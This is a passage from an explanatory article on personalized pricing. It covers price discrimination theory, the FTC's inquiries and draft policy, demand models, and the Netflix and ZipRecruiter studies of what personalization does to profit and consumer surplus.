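# Personalized Pricing Algorithms and the Buyer's Interest

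## What personalized pricing is and whose interests the system serves

Personalized pricing means using data about a person to set the price or discount a seller offers them. The data may be a postcode, a purchase history, the make of a phone or an estimate of income. An online shop, an airline or a ride-hailing app can pass this data to software that picks a price for each visitor as the page loads. Economists class this as a form of price discrimination, which means charging buyers different prices for the same thing and does not imply prejudice.

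Critics and several recent laws call the practice surveillance pricing, as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) once did. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), businesses, pricing experts and the FTC's current chair, Andrew Ferguson, have criticized that name. Novak (2026), in *What's the Difference Between Surveillance Pricing and Dynamic Pricing?*, treats "surveillance pricing" and "personalized pricing" as synonyms that differ only in tone. In some official usage, "surveillance pricing" is the broader term. In the FTC staff overview *The Rise of Surveillance Pricing*, it also covers which products a seller shows each person. The FTC now uses "personalized pricing" and ties the definition to what a company believes an individual is willing to spend. That belief can be wrong, and the seller may charge less than it believes the buyer would pay. Capobianco (2021), an OECD competition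 official, notes in the slides *Personalised Pricing in the Digital Era* that a personalized price need not equal the most a buyer would pay.

### Five buyers and one product

A buyer's willingness to pay is the highest price they would accept. Someone who would pay up to $10 for a film download and pays $6 gains $4. Consumer surplus is the sum of those gains over everyone who buys. A uniform price is one price for all buyers, and the optimal uniform price is the one that earns the seller the most.

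Suppose five people each want one download. They value it at $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2, and supplying it costs nothing.

| Price | Buyers served | Seller's profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 for all | 1 | $10 | $0 |
| $8 for all | 2 | $16 | $2 |
| $6 for all | 3 | $18 | $6 |
| $4 for all | 4 | $16 | $12 |
| $2 for all | 5 | $10 | $20 |
| Each buyer's own willingness to pay | 5 | $30 | $0 |

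A seller limited to one price picks $6. Two people go without, although each would pay more than the download costs to supply. Cutting the price to $4 would bring in $4 from a fourth buyer, but the seller would lose $2 on each of the three existing sales, or $6 in total. In *Price Discrimination*, the economist Hal Varian (1987) describes this as the general motive for the practice. Whenever a price exceeds the cost of one more unit, he explains, somebody who isn't buying would pay more than that cost. The seller would profit by lowering the price for that person alone, but may lose money by lowering it for everyone.

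If the seller instead knows all five valuations and charges each person exactly that amount, everyone buys. Profit rises from $18 to $30 and consumer surplus falls from $6 to zero, so total gains, meaning the sum of the two, rise from $24 to $30. Half of the extra $12 in profit comes from the two newcomers, who pay $4 and $2 for the download and are no better off than if they had gone without it. The other half comes from the two keenest buyers, who previously kept $4 and $2 in surplus.

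Economists call this outcome efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. An outcome can be efficient regardless of who holds the gains. Varian proves that a perfectly informed monopolist reaches an efficient outcome by maximizing its own gain, when its only constraint is that the buyer end up no worse off than without the trade.

The *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) accepts the theoretical result that a monopolist that could personalize prices perfectly would capture the whole consumer surplus. It adds that real sellers know less about buyers than perfect personalization requires and usually face competitors.

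According to Varian, any such scheme needs a seller who has some market power, can sort buyers, and can prevent resale. If the buyer who paid $2 could resell the download for $5, the seller would lose the $10 sale. Sellers block resale by contract, as computer makers did with educational discounts, or by altering the product, as with student editions of software. In *Personalised Pricing*, Joost Poort and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) think that online selling often meets all three conditions. They point to detailed customer profiles, the strong position of platforms such as Amazon and Booking.com, and goods, like plane tickets, that buyers usually cannot resell.

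### The three degrees of price discrimination

The standard classification of price discrimination goes back to the economist Arthur Cecil Pigou in 1920. In first-degree, or perfect, price discrimination, the seller charges the most each buyer is willing to pay for every unit, as in the last row of the table. In second-degree discrimination, the price depends on how much a person buys, and everybody faces the same schedule. For example, a large box of cinema popcorn costs less per gram than a small one. The seller needs no information about individual buyers, because they choose their own price by choosing a size. In third-degree discrimination, the seller charges different groups different prices, as with student and child discounts.

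Under third-degree price discrimination, the effect on the five buyers depends partly on what the seller can see. Suppose the seller can see only who holds a student card, and the buyers who value the product at $6, $4 and $2 hold one. The most profitable prices are then $8 for the public and $4 for students, which give a profit of $24 and a consumer surplus of $4. Compared with the uniform price, the $10 and $8 buyers are each $2 worse off and the $6 buyer is $2 better off. The $4 buyer now buys, and the $2 buyer still does not. If only the $4 and $2 buyers had held cards, the price for everyone else would have stayed at $6, and nobody would have paid more than before.

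Most personalized pricing is third-degree price discrimination with much smaller groups. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that a seller can divide students further into rich and poor by neighbourhood or device, and each division brings the price closer to what the people in that group would pay. They regard the first degree as a benchmark that real sellers are unlikely to reach. Today's pricing software fits rather well with what Pigou originally called the second degree, which lies between these two. According to the university lecture notes *Price Discrimination*, he meant an approximation to the first degree using a limited number of prices, and the term later came to mean quantity discounts.

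Some price differences fall outside the classification because they reflect cost. Varian prefers the economist George Stigler's definition, under which a seller discriminates when the ratio of price to marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit) differs between similar goods. An insurer that charges a driver more after three crashes expects to pay out more on that policy. Raising the premium because the driver's records suggest they never shop around would also use personal data, but it would be price discrimination. Ferguson, in a 2024 statement quoted in Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC announces inquiry into surveillance pricing*, called pricing by personal data "ancient and commonplace" in fields such as insurance and credit.

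### Dynamic pricing, price tests and steering

Three other practices can look like personalized pricing to a shopper. Suppose Ana and Ben open the same page for a $40 kettle at the same moment.

- The shop is running out of kettles, so the price goes to $44 for both. This is dynamic pricing: the price moves with time, supply or demand but is the same for everyone at a given moment.
- The site assigns prices at random, and Ana happens to get $44 while Ben gets $40. This is a price test, which the seller runs to learn how demand responds. Nothing about Ana played a part.
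- Ana sees $44 because her browsing record suggests that she rarely compares shops. This is personalized pricing.
- The kettle costs $40 for both, but Ana's record leads the site to put a $70 model at the top of her results. This is steering. Each product's price is the same for all, and Ana may still spend more than Ben.

Capobianco likewise excludes dynamic pricing, price tests, steering and targeted advertising from the definition. These distinctions are clear in theory, but shoppers can find it hard to tell which practice they are seeing. When a traveller returns to an airline's site and finds a higher fare, the plane may have filled up, or the system may have recorded the first visit and inferred that the traveller is a serious buyer. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius recount an early dispute in which Amazon customers found that DVD prices dropped once they deleted their cookies, the small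 files a site uses to recognize a returning browser. Amazon replied that it had been testing prices and had not based them on customers' demographic profiles, and it refunded the people affected. Random price tests can also lead to personalized pricing, since a seller can later use the results to identify which kinds of customer will pay $44.

### The system's objective

An optimizer is a system that chooses the action scoring highest on a set objective, which in pricing is usually the seller's expected profit. Given all five buyers' valuations, an optimizer returns five prices and a profit of $30. The seller operates the system and chose its objective, while the buyer supplies data and receives a price. Such a system is misaligned with the buyer in the sense that pursuing its objective can leave the buyer worse off, as it left the $10 buyer $4 worse off. "Misaligned" doesn't imply that the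 system malfunctioned or that every buyer loses, and one can argue over whether the word suits a tool that never worked for the buyer. The student who valued the download at $6 got it for $4 because that group price earned the seller the most. Any gain to buyers is a by-product, since the calculation doesn't include consumer surplus.

### From haggling to the price tag to online data

Individual prices are older than uniform ones. Buyers and sellers of ordinary goods commonly haggled before the late nineteenth century. People still haggle over goods from refrigerators to aircraft, which Varian interprets as an attempt at first-degree discrimination. Quakers were early to charge everybody one price, because they thought it wrong to charge people different prices for the same thing (Public Radio East, 2015).

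Department stores made fixed prices common. The magazine American Heritage traces the practice to the Paris shopkeeper Aristide Boucicaut, who marked fixed prices on all goods and let people browse. A. T. Stewart, Macy's, Wanamaker's and Marshall Field's adopted his policies in the United States. John Wanamaker remembered the older way of trading as "the law of the jungle". Price tags appeared at Macy's and Wanamaker's around 1870, as much for convenience as on principle, because a big store needed many clerks and price tags meant they did not have to be expert hagglers. J.C. Penney, founded in 1902, built a chain on low fixed prices and what it called the golden rule. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius open their chapter with its bankruptcy in May 2020 and ask, without fully answering, whether fixed prices are in decline too.

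In 1987, Varian gave two reasons why perfect price discrimination was rare. Buyers seldom believe a seller who says "take it or leave it", since the seller usually gains by continuing to bargain after a refusal, and the seller does not know what each buyer would pay. Online selling weakens both obstacles. Buyers cannot bargain with a checkout page, and by 2001 McKinsey consultants were writing that companies could track customers' behaviour on the internet and adjust prices to match. The FTC's staff overview attributes the change to three developments: detailed data on individuals, algorithms that predict behaviour from such data, and shop systems, including electronic kiosks in physical stores, that can show each person a different offer. Online shoppers also lose a safeguard because they do not see what others pay, whereas everyone in a store can read the same shelf label.

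Regulators and legislators have taken up the subject quickly. In 2024 the FTC ordered eight firms that sell or advise on pricing technology to hand over information for a study, and its staff published the first findings in 2025. The draft policy statement followed in August 2026. In October 2026 the agency ordered nine sellers, including Delta, Uber, Instacart and Walmart, to document how they set prices. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) stresses that the orders are an inquiry and contain no accusation of lawbreaking. On November 12 the New York City Council voted 44 to 5 for a ban, according to *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026). Seattle had enacted one the month before, and New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland already had similar laws.

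All this has happened with little evidence of how common personalized pricing is. The FTC concedes in its draft that the extent of the practice is "not well understood", and Smalley reports that grocers, airlines and ride-hailing firms are widely suspected of it, with little public proof. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought its use was limited when they wrote, and suggested that sellers might fear angering customers or lack good enough data. They also acknowledged that some of it goes unnoticed, for instance when a shop posts one price and emails each customer a different coupon.

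The fear of angry customers has some basis. In a survey of 1,233 Dutch adults that Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius ran in April 2016, 72% leaned towards prohibiting online price discrimination and more than 80% considered it unfair. About 65% still found it unacceptable when the question described it as a discount, and whether the discount went to them or to other people made little difference. A second survey that November asked about fifteen specific practices, and respondents generally approved of only three: student discounts, quantity discounts and supermarket loyalty cards. American retailers are now most anxious to keep loyalty offers, as the National Retail Federation made clear in PBS's *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing*. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius observe that these offers are also among the easier places to hide a personal price,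 because cardholders rarely see one another's discounts.

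## How a pricing system estimates what each buyer will pay

A seller that knew what each of the five film buyers would pay could choose the most profitable prices directly. Real sellers have to estimate what buyers will pay, and their software does this in a repeating cycle. It collects data about a visitor and condenses them into features, the numbers that a statistical model takes as input. A demand model then predicts how likely the visitor is to buy at each possible price. The software shows the price with the highest expected profit and adds the visitor's decision to the model's training data.

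### From clicks to features

Much of what the public knows about the data these systems use comes from research summaries by FTC staff (2025), who read documents from six of the firms questioned in 2024. The request for a page includes the visitor's IP address (which gives a rough location), device type, browser and language setting. Code on the page can then record how far down the visitor scrolls, whether they highlight a product's name with the mouse, how much of a video they watch, and what they leave in the cart. Retailers often add their own records of past purchases, and they can import data from loyalty programmes, booking systems, customer-support platforms and data brokers (companies that trade in personal information).

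An identifier, such as a browser cookie or the email address a shopper types at checkout, ties these records to one person. The resulting profile can include what the shopper does on different devices and in physical shops. According to the FTC staff, what someone does at an in-store touchscreen could influence the promotions they receive weeks or months later.

Many features are simple counts and dates, such as the number of days since the last purchase. A classic feature from supermarket research is a loyalty measure built from a household's past purchases. Guadagni and Little (1983) used it, along with prices and promotions, to predict which brand the household would choose, according to the online textbook chapter *Structural Models in Marketing*. Other features are guesses about a person's circumstances. In one of the FTC staff's examples, a shopper chooses fast delivery for infant formula,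 and the retailer infers that the shopper is a rushed parent who may care less about price. A retailer could infer the opposite about a shopper who sorts a page from lowest to highest price. The vendors' documents did not fully explain how they make these inferences, and the staff give no figures on how often the inferences are right.

### From features to a price

The demand model estimates D(p, x), the probability that a visitor with features x will buy at price p. If supplying one more unit costs c, the expected profit from showing that visitor the price p is

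(p − c) × D(p, x)

and the software picks the p that makes this as large as possible. Suppose the seller raises the price by a tiny amount. It earns that much more whenever the visitor still buys, and it loses the whole margin, p − c, whenever the increase puts the visitor off. At the best price the two effects cancel out:

D = (p − c) × (−D′)

Here D′ is the rate at which the purchase probability changes as the price rises, which is a negative number. Economists usually express the response as an elasticity, e = −p × D′ / D. This is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. Replacing −D′ with e × D / p and cancelling D leaves 1 = e × (p − c) / p, which rearranges to the markup rule:

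p = c × e / (e − 1)

A seller with a cost of $10 charges $20 to a group with an elasticity of 2 and $13.33 to a group with an elasticity of 4. Both groups cost the same to serve, so the $6.67 difference comes entirely from how they respond to price. Charging the second group $20 would triple the margin on each sale, but only about a fifth of the buyers would remain, and profit from that group would fall by about 40%.

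These figures assume that each group's elasticity is the same at every price. Usually it changes with the price, so the software must search for the price at which the rule holds. The rule also works only when elasticity is above 1. Below that, a price increase raises revenue while the seller supplies fewer units, so the seller can increase profit by raising the price until buyers become more sensitive.

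The probability of buying does not appear in the markup rule, so two visitors with the same elasticity should see the same price even if one has an 80% chance of buying and the other a 10% chance. However, the usual demand models tie elasticity to that probability. The logit, a common type, adds up a score from the visitor's features, subtracts b × p for the price, and converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Elasticity is then b × p × (1 − D), where D is the probability of buying. If b is 0.2 and the price is $20, the visitor with an 80% chance of buying has an elasticity of 0.8, and the one with a 10% chance has an elasticity of 3.6. The recommended price is therefore higher for the first visitor, although b is the same for both. A seller that has learned only who is likely to buy can use such a model to set individual prices, but those prices depend heavily on the assumed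 shape of the demand curve.

Many visitors have never bought the product, so the model has little evidence of what they would pay for it. *Counterfactual Inference for Consumer Choice Across Many Product Categories* (2019) addresses this by pooling information across categories, so that a shopper's behaviour with one kind of product informs the estimate for another. When tested on purchases not used in its training, the model could distinguish which shoppers were most sensitive to a given product's price. In simulations of personally targeted discounts, the benefits of personalization were also substantially larger with this model than with simpler ones.

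### Past sales, price tests and bandits

Past sales are the obvious training data, but they can be misleading because managers set the old prices in response to demand. Suppose a hotel charges $100 in November and fills 40 rooms, then charges $200 in August and fills 90. In its records, higher prices go with more bookings, so a model without data on the season would recommend raising prices further. Including the month as a feature solves this problem, but managers also respond to things that nobody records, such as a rival's closure or a busy phone line.

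Personalization can make the problem worse. Once a seller charges keen buyers more, the high prices in its records go mostly to keen buyers, and the model may underestimate how much higher prices deter people. If the price has never changed, the records contain no direct evidence of how buyers would respond to a change.

A price test avoids this because chance alone decides who sees which price. The recruitment site ZipRecruiter randomized its prices before building the model in Dubé and Misra's *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, and Instacart has run price tests on groceries. Tests are expensive because some visitors see prices that earn the seller less. Tests also need many visitors. If a seller divides 10,000 people into 100 types and tries three prices on each type, only about 33 people of each type see any one price.

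A seller cannot find out what a particular person will pay by testing prices on that person alone. Shiller (2016) points out in *Personalized Price Discrimination Using Big Data* that the seller would have to make the same person several different take-it-or-leave-it offers, and the person would have to be too short-sighted to catch on. Even a price that only one person sees is therefore based on how other people with similar features have behaved.

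A bandit algorithm, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, reduces the profit lost to testing by showing the more profitable prices to more visitors as results come in. Suppose a product costs $5 to supply and the seller tries $9, $12 and $15 on 100 visitors each. If 40, 30 and 15 of them buy, the profit per visitor is $1.60, $2.10 and $1.50. The algorithm then shows $12 to most new visitors. It still shows the other two prices occasionally, because 100 visitors is a small sample and a seller that stops offering $9 also stops learning how people respond to it. A contextual bandit also takes each visitor's features into account, which turns the price test into personalized pricing, and the test may have no clear end date.

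Each result fed back into the system adds only a little information. A purchase at $12 shows that the buyer would pay at least $12, and a refusal suggests that they would not pay that much, at least that day. Buyers may also respond strategically. Shiller cites theoretical work in which shoppers realize that buying at a high price will bring them more high prices, and change their behaviour enough to eliminate the seller's gain. Shiller argues that prices based on browsing are harder to manipulate, because few people could work out which of their habits raise a price, and fewer would change thousands of habits to save money on one product.

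### What browsing history added for Netflix

Shiller's main result is an estimate of how much browsing data were worth to Netflix in 2006, when the company rented out DVDs by post. The data came from a panel of computer users who had agreed to let the research firm ComScore track them. The cleaned data covered 61,312 users, including their demographics and visits to 4,788 websites. For most users, the data did not directly show whether they subscribed to Netflix, so Shiller counted anyone who averaged more than two page views per visit to Netflix's site as a subscriber. By that rule, 15.75% of users subscribed, which is within a percentage point of an estimate based on Netflix's own figures.

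Shiller first predicted each user's probability of subscribing. With thousands of variables, some will match subscription by chance, a problem known as overfitting. Shiller therefore used a method that discards weak predictors, and kept 5,000 users out of the estimation to measure how precise the predictions were. The strongest predictors included visits to the film sites IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes, but also to Amazon and Wikipedia.

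The second step was harder because Netflix's prices had hardly varied, so Shiller could not learn from the data how users would respond to different ones. Shiller instead assumed that Netflix had already chosen its most profitable markup. Its prices were about 59% above cost, and under the markup rule, that maximizes profit only if the average elasticity is about 2.7. Shiller combined this elasticity with an assumed spread of valuations around each user's predicted average to get a demand curve for every user, then used the curves to calculate personalized prices and the resulting profit.

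In the published version, Shiller (2020) finds that personalizing prices by browsing history would have raised profit by 12.99%. Demographics alone, including income, age, race, household size and region, would have raised it by 0.25%. The corresponding figures in the 2016 working paper were 14.55% and 0.30%, and that version describes the prices in more detail:

| User's place in the range of personalized prices | Price compared with the standard price |
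|---|---|
| Highest | about 63% more |
| 99th percentile | about 17% more |
| 90th percentile | about 4% more |
| Median | about 4% less |
| Lowest | nearly 10% less |

Most users would have paid slightly less than before, but a small number would have paid much more, and total consumer surplus would have fallen by 1.79%. Shiller also simulated a version in which personalization could only lower prices. Profit still rose, by 3.69%, and no user was worse off.

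Netflix never charged these prices. The percentage gains are relative to total profit after fixed costs, which was about $65 million in 2006, so a gain of 14.55% is only about $9.5 million, or just under 1% of Netflix's revenue. The simulation also leaves out customer anger and any response from rivals. Another weakness is its assumption that Netflix had priced optimally, though the percentage gain stayed roughly the same when Shiller supposed that the best prices were double the actual ones. Because both estimates rest on the same assumptions, the contrast between browsing data and demographics is more reliable than either figure alone.

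### Coupons and steering

A seller can charge people different amounts without posting different prices. For the two groups with elasticities of 2 and 4, the seller can set a list price of $20 for everyone and send the second group a $6.67 coupon. The first group then pays $20 and the second pays $13.33, as they would with individual prices, provided that everyone in the second group uses the coupon and nobody else can get one. Some sellers apply the coupon automatically, which Shiller considers different from personalized pricing "in name alone".

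If the seller had to charge both groups the same price, its best price would be between $13.33 and $20. People without a coupon therefore pay more than they would under a uniform price, but what they pay looks to them like an ordinary list price.

FTC staff describe a pharmacy that infers its regular customers will buy over-the-counter medicines anyway, so it leaves them out of a promotion and sends discount codes to occasional buyers who may stop shopping there. Even a little data helps with this targeting. In a separate overview of published research, FTC staff cite a 1996 study by Peter Rossi and colleagues, in which knowing about just one past purchase could raise the revenue from coupons by 50% compared with sending them to everyone.

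Steering software has the same objective, but it chooses an order of products instead of a price. For each possible order, it multiplies the margin on every product by the probability that this shopper will buy it, and adds up the results. Suppose a shop earns $10 on the $40 kettle and $25 on the $70 one. With the $40 kettle on top, Ana has a 30% chance of buying it and a 5% chance of buying the other, for an expected profit of $4.25. With the $70 kettle on top, she has a 15% chance of buying each, and the expected profit is $5.25. Ana is less likely to buy a kettle with the second order, but her expected spending rises from $15.50 to $16.50.

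In the best-known example from the FTC staff's summaries, a retailer profiles a shopper as a new parent and deliberately puts higher-priced baby thermometers on the first page of their search results, based on their postcode and the time of purchase. Each thermometer could cost the same for every shopper, in which case comparing price tags would not reveal the targeting.

### The FTC's study of pricing vendors

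The summaries came from a study that the FTC opened in July 2024 by a vote of 5 to 0. The agency used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information from companies for research with no specific law enforcement purpose. It sent orders to Mastercard, JPMorgan Chase, the consultancies Accenture and McKinsey, and four software firms. According to American Banker's *FTC probes JPMorgan Chase, MasterCard over consumer data privacy*, Revionics and PROS sell price-optimization software, Bloomreach sells an online-shop platform with marketing automation, and Task Software supplies point-of-sale systems to casinos, stadiums and restaurants. The FTC asked all eight companies about their products, data and clients, and about the effects on the prices people pay.

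The staff published their first findings in January 2025, using documents from every firm except JPMorgan Chase and Task Software. They describe three kinds of tool, which sellers can combine:

- **Price targeting tools** recommend prices from data on shoppers, competitors and market conditions. An office-supplies chain, for example, could set different prices for each store and show website visitors the prices of the store nearest to them. Some tools update prices monthly and others every minute.
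- **Segmentation and profiling tools** sort people into groups for advertisements, promotions and coupons.
- **Search and ranking tools** decide which products a shopper sees first. The study had not set out to cover these, but some vendors included them in their answers.

The vendors had at least 250 clients between them, including grocers, clothing shops, car rental companies and online casinos. That count includes clients using tools that set prices for whole stores, and businesses that sell only to other businesses, so it doesn't show how many firms personalize prices. The vendors claim that their tools raise revenue by 2–5% and profit margins by 1–4%, but these figures are self-reported and cover more than personalized pricing. Some of the vendors objected to the suggestion that their tools set individual prices at all.

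The use cases in the summaries, including the thermometers and the pharmacy, are hypothetical. The FTC said it had to protect the firms' trade secrets, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit noted the heavy redactions in *FTC Releases Initial Findings on Surveillance Pricing Study*. The study did not measure how often sellers personalize prices, or what buyers pay as a result. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said that retailers "frequently use" personal information to set tailored prices, which goes further than the summaries, since they mostly describe what the tools can or could do. FTC staff called the practice "relatively nascent" in a blog post the same day.

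The commissioners had agreed to open the study, but they split 3 to 2 over releasing the summaries. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, accused the outgoing Democratic majority of rushing out early impressions to meet a political deadline. Ferguson argued that publishing hypothetical cases in place of robust findings could damage trust in such studies, and that firms might cooperate less if they feared damaging information would come out before they had supplied all their evidence. Melissa Holyoak, the other Republican commissioner, joined the dissent. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, had supported the study from the start but objected to calling its subject "surveillance pricing", because the name could suggest the practice was necessarily nefarious.

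Ferguson's dissent asked the commission to let the staff finish their work and issue a full report. But after becoming chair, he closed the study and declined to release its full findings, according to Smalley (2026) in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*. Novak (2026), in *Trump's FTC Wants You to Call Surveillance Pricing 'Personalized Pricing'*, was surprised when the same administration proposed its policy statement on personalized pricing.

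The FTC now says it "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from the 2024 study because it had questioned middlemen. That fairly describes the gap in the summaries, although they did show what data the tools can use and what vendors promise their clients. In October 2026, the FTC sent orders to the sellers themselves and gave them 45 days to answer. The orders also require companies that employ gig workers to explain how they use personal data to set each worker's pay.

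## The ZipRecruiter experiments

Shiller could only simulate personalized prices, but Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra, economists at the University of Chicago, tested theirs on paying customers. In 2015 the recruitment site ZipRecruiter was reconsidering its prices and let them run two experiments. It also allowed them to publish its name. Their article, *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, appeared in the Journal of Political Economy in 2023 and is a rare public account of such a system from inside a firm.

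ZipRecruiter is free for job seekers and charges employers a monthly subscription. The study covers new customers that the company called "starters", typically firms with fewer than 50 employees and one to three jobs to fill. Each employer answered questions about itself and the job, then reached a page that showed a price and requested a credit card. The standard price was $99 a month. The pricing system used only the employers' answers, not cookies or browsing records.

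### Ten random prices

Between August 28 and September 29, 2015, 7,867 employers reached the payment page, and each saw one of ten prices, assigned at random. The last column below is the price multiplied by the share of employers who subscribed.

| Monthly price | Share who subscribed | First-month revenue per employer |
|---|---|---|
| $19 | 36% | $7 |
| $39 | 32% | $12 |
| $59 | 27% | $16 |
| $79 | 29% | $23 |
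| $99 (standard) | 24% | $24 |
| $159 | 20% | $32 |
| $199 | 18% | $36 |
| $249 | 17% | $42 |
| $299 | 13% | $39 |
| $399 | 11% | $44 |

Doubling the price from $99 to $199 reduced ZipRecruiter's new subscriptions by only a quarter. Serving one more employer costs the company almost nothing, so nearly all of this revenue is profit, and $99 was too low to maximize it. Unlike most price tests, this one paid for itself, since ZipRecruiter earned 14% more per employer during the test than it would have by charging everybody $99, according to Dubé and Misra's earlier draft, *Scalable Price Targeting* (2019).

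Higher prices also made subscribers leave sooner. Of those who signed up at $99, 38% stayed for at least four months, compared with 25% at $399. Ranking the prices by four months of revenue instead of one still gave much the same order.

### From a registration form to a price

Dubé and Misra turned twelve of the questions on the form into 133 yes-or-no features, such as whether the job was full-time or in British Columbia. They then fitted a logit model with the score

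a(x) − b(x) × p

Each of the features x can change both a, the general appeal of the service, and b, the sensitivity to the price p. That gives 266 possible effects to estimate from fewer than 8,000 decisions, so overfitting is likely.

LASSO, short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", limits this overfitting. It chooses effects to maximize the model's fit to the data minus a penalty that grows with the effects' total size. An effect that improves the fit by less than its penalty is set to exactly zero and drops out of the model. The economists set the strength of the penalty by repeatedly fitting the model to part of the data and checking its predictions on the rest.

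The method predicted 76.9% of decisions correctly for employers it had not been trained on, against 70.3% for a model that kept every effect. Predicting "no" for everyone would have done about as well, because more than three-quarters of employers declined to subscribe. Setting prices, though, depends on how the probability of subscribing changes with the price.

LASSO alone gives one estimate of each effect and no measure of how wrong that estimate might be. Dubé and Misra wanted a posterior distribution, which describes how probable different values are given the data. They approximated one by running LASSO 100 times, each time giving the employers new random weights so that some counted for more than others. If an estimate depends on a few unusual employers, it will vary a lot from run to run. Each run kept between 58 and 188 effects.

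The system then chooses the price with the highest average expected profit across all 100 versions of the model. This can differ from the best price under the average estimate. Suppose two equally likely versions put the most an employer will pay at $100 and $300. Charging the average, $200, would succeed half the time and earn $100 on average. Charging $300 would also succeed half the time, but earn $150 on average. In *Scalable Price Targeting*, allowing for this uncertainty raised the recommended uniform price from $241 to $281. Calculating one employer's price took about 19 microseconds, so the system could do it as the page loaded.

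### The predicted gain in profit

Under the markup rule, the most profitable price for a product that costs nothing to supply is the one at which elasticity equals 1. The model's estimated elasticity was 0.33 at $99, 0.82 at $249 and 1.15 at $399. In the published article, the optimal uniform price is $327.

| Pricing | Predicted share subscribing | Predicted revenue per employer |
|---|---|---|
| $99 for all | 25% | $25.09 |
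| $327 for all | 12% | $39.01 |
| Personalized, from $126 to $6,292 | 12% | $46.57 |
| Personalized, with a $499 cap | 13% | $42.21 |

Raising the uniform price from $99 to $327 would increase profit by 55%. Personalizing prices would add another 19% over that, for a combined gain of 86%. About two-thirds of the dollar gain comes from finding a better uniform price, which requires almost no information about individual employers. When Dubé and Misra left the features out of the model, the optimal uniform price hardly changed, at $324.

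Still, 19% is far more than the 0.25% that Shiller estimated for demographic data at Netflix. One likely reason is that ZipRecruiter's form asked about the job the employer wanted to fill. Even so, the personalized prices would earn only about 30% of what perfect price discrimination would.

About a quarter of the recommended prices were above $399, the highest price in the test, and many were above $1,000. The data contain no direct evidence of how employers respond to prices above $399, so these recommendations depend on the assumed shape of the demand curve. ZipRecruiter's managers were unwilling to go above $499, partly for this reason but mainly because they feared losing customers' goodwill. With a $499 cap, the predicted gain over the $327 price falls from 19% to 8%.

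### The test on new customers

The second experiment ran from October 27 to November 17, 2015, with employers who had not paid for the service before. ZipRecruiter randomly assigned them to the old price of $99, a uniform price of $249, or a personalized price of up to $499. The managers preferred $249 to the model's recommendation because similar prices were common in the industry. They also rounded personalized prices down to end in 9, so an employer with a recommended price of $183 saw $179.

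| Pricing | Employers | Share who subscribed | Revenue per employer | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $99 for all | 1,360 | 23% | $22.57 | $25.50 |
| $249 for all | 1,430 | 15% | $37.79 | $38.37 |
| Personalized, up to $499 | 2,485 | 15% | $41.59 | $41.05 |

The predictions, which used only the September data, were close for both new pricing schemes. Personalized prices earned 84% more than the $99 price and 10% more than the $249 price. The first difference is far too large to be due to chance. The second is less certain, with a p-value of 0.069, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Dubé and Misra put the probability that personalization was more profitable than the $249 price at 87%.

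ZipRecruiter never tested $327 or the uncapped prices, so the 19% gain remains a prediction. Soon after the first experiment, the company raised its standard price to $249 and kept it there until at least May 2021.

### Who gains depends on the baseline price

*When Agents Shop for You* (2026) calls the study's distributional effects on buyers ambiguous. Much of the ambiguity comes from the choice of baseline price. Dubé and Misra use $327, reasoning that ZipRecruiter would eventually have learned what its customers would pay and raised its price anyway. This baseline separates the effect of personalization from the effect of correcting a price that was too low.

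With personalized prices, 63% of employers in the September data would pay less than that baseline, and the median price would be $277. In the second experiment, nearly 70% of the employers in the personalized group saw a price below $327. Small companies and those offering part-time jobs were the most likely to pay less, while employers offering good job benefits were the most likely to pay more.

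Total consumer surplus nevertheless falls by 25%, from about $95 to $71 per employer, because the minority who pay more lose a great deal. Buyers lose roughly $3 for every extra dollar that ZipRecruiter earns. Some of the lost surplus goes to nobody, because employers who would have subscribed at $327 may refuse a much higher price.

If the baseline is instead the $99 that ZipRecruiter charged before the experiments, no employer gains, because every recommended price was higher. The 2021 working-paper version of *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* reports a 47% fall in consumer surplus from this baseline. The abstract of the published article still compares profit with the $99 price but no longer includes the 47% figure. The table below repeats the comparison for all three uniform prices.

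| Baseline price | Employers who would pay less | Change in consumer surplus, no cap | Change in consumer surplus, $499 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $99, the old price | None | −47% | −31% |
| $249, the price ZipRecruiter adopted | Fewer than half | −32% | −11% |
| $327, the optimal uniform price | 63% | −25% | −2% |

The best baseline depends on the question. Comparing personalized prices with $327 shows what the employers' data added. Comparing them with $99 shows how buyers were affected by the whole project, including the price test that revealed how much they would pay. The $249 price is also a good baseline because ZipRecruiter went on to charge it. The technology industry association CCIA cites the study to support its view that personalized pricing mostly resembles discounts for price-sensitive customers. That description is fair when the baseline is $327, but nobody received a discount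 from $99.

With the cap, buyers lose 2% of their surplus against the $327 baseline instead of 25%, and ZipRecruiter still gains a predicted 8% in profit. Most of the harm to buyers in that comparison therefore comes from the very high prices that the managers refused to charge.

These surplus figures are less certain than the revenue figures. The second experiment could check how many employers subscribed and what they paid, but not the most they would have paid. That maximum comes from the model's demand curve, including the part above $399, where no prices were tested. *Scalable Price Targeting* reports a 4.6% loss from uncapped personalization against its own optimal uniform price of $281, although its dollar amounts imply a loss of about 19%. One difference between the versions of the paper is how they handle the few estimates in which a higher price makes an employer more likely to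 subscribe. Dubé and Misra also replaced LASSO with two different neural networks, which gave optimal uniform prices of $302 and $364. Total consumer surplus fell under personalization with all three methods, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

### Giving more weight to buyers who start with less

Consumer surplus counts a dollar equally whoever receives it. Dubé and Misra also use a family of averages that favours equality:

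S = [(V₁^r + V₂^r + … + V_N^r) / N]^(1/r)

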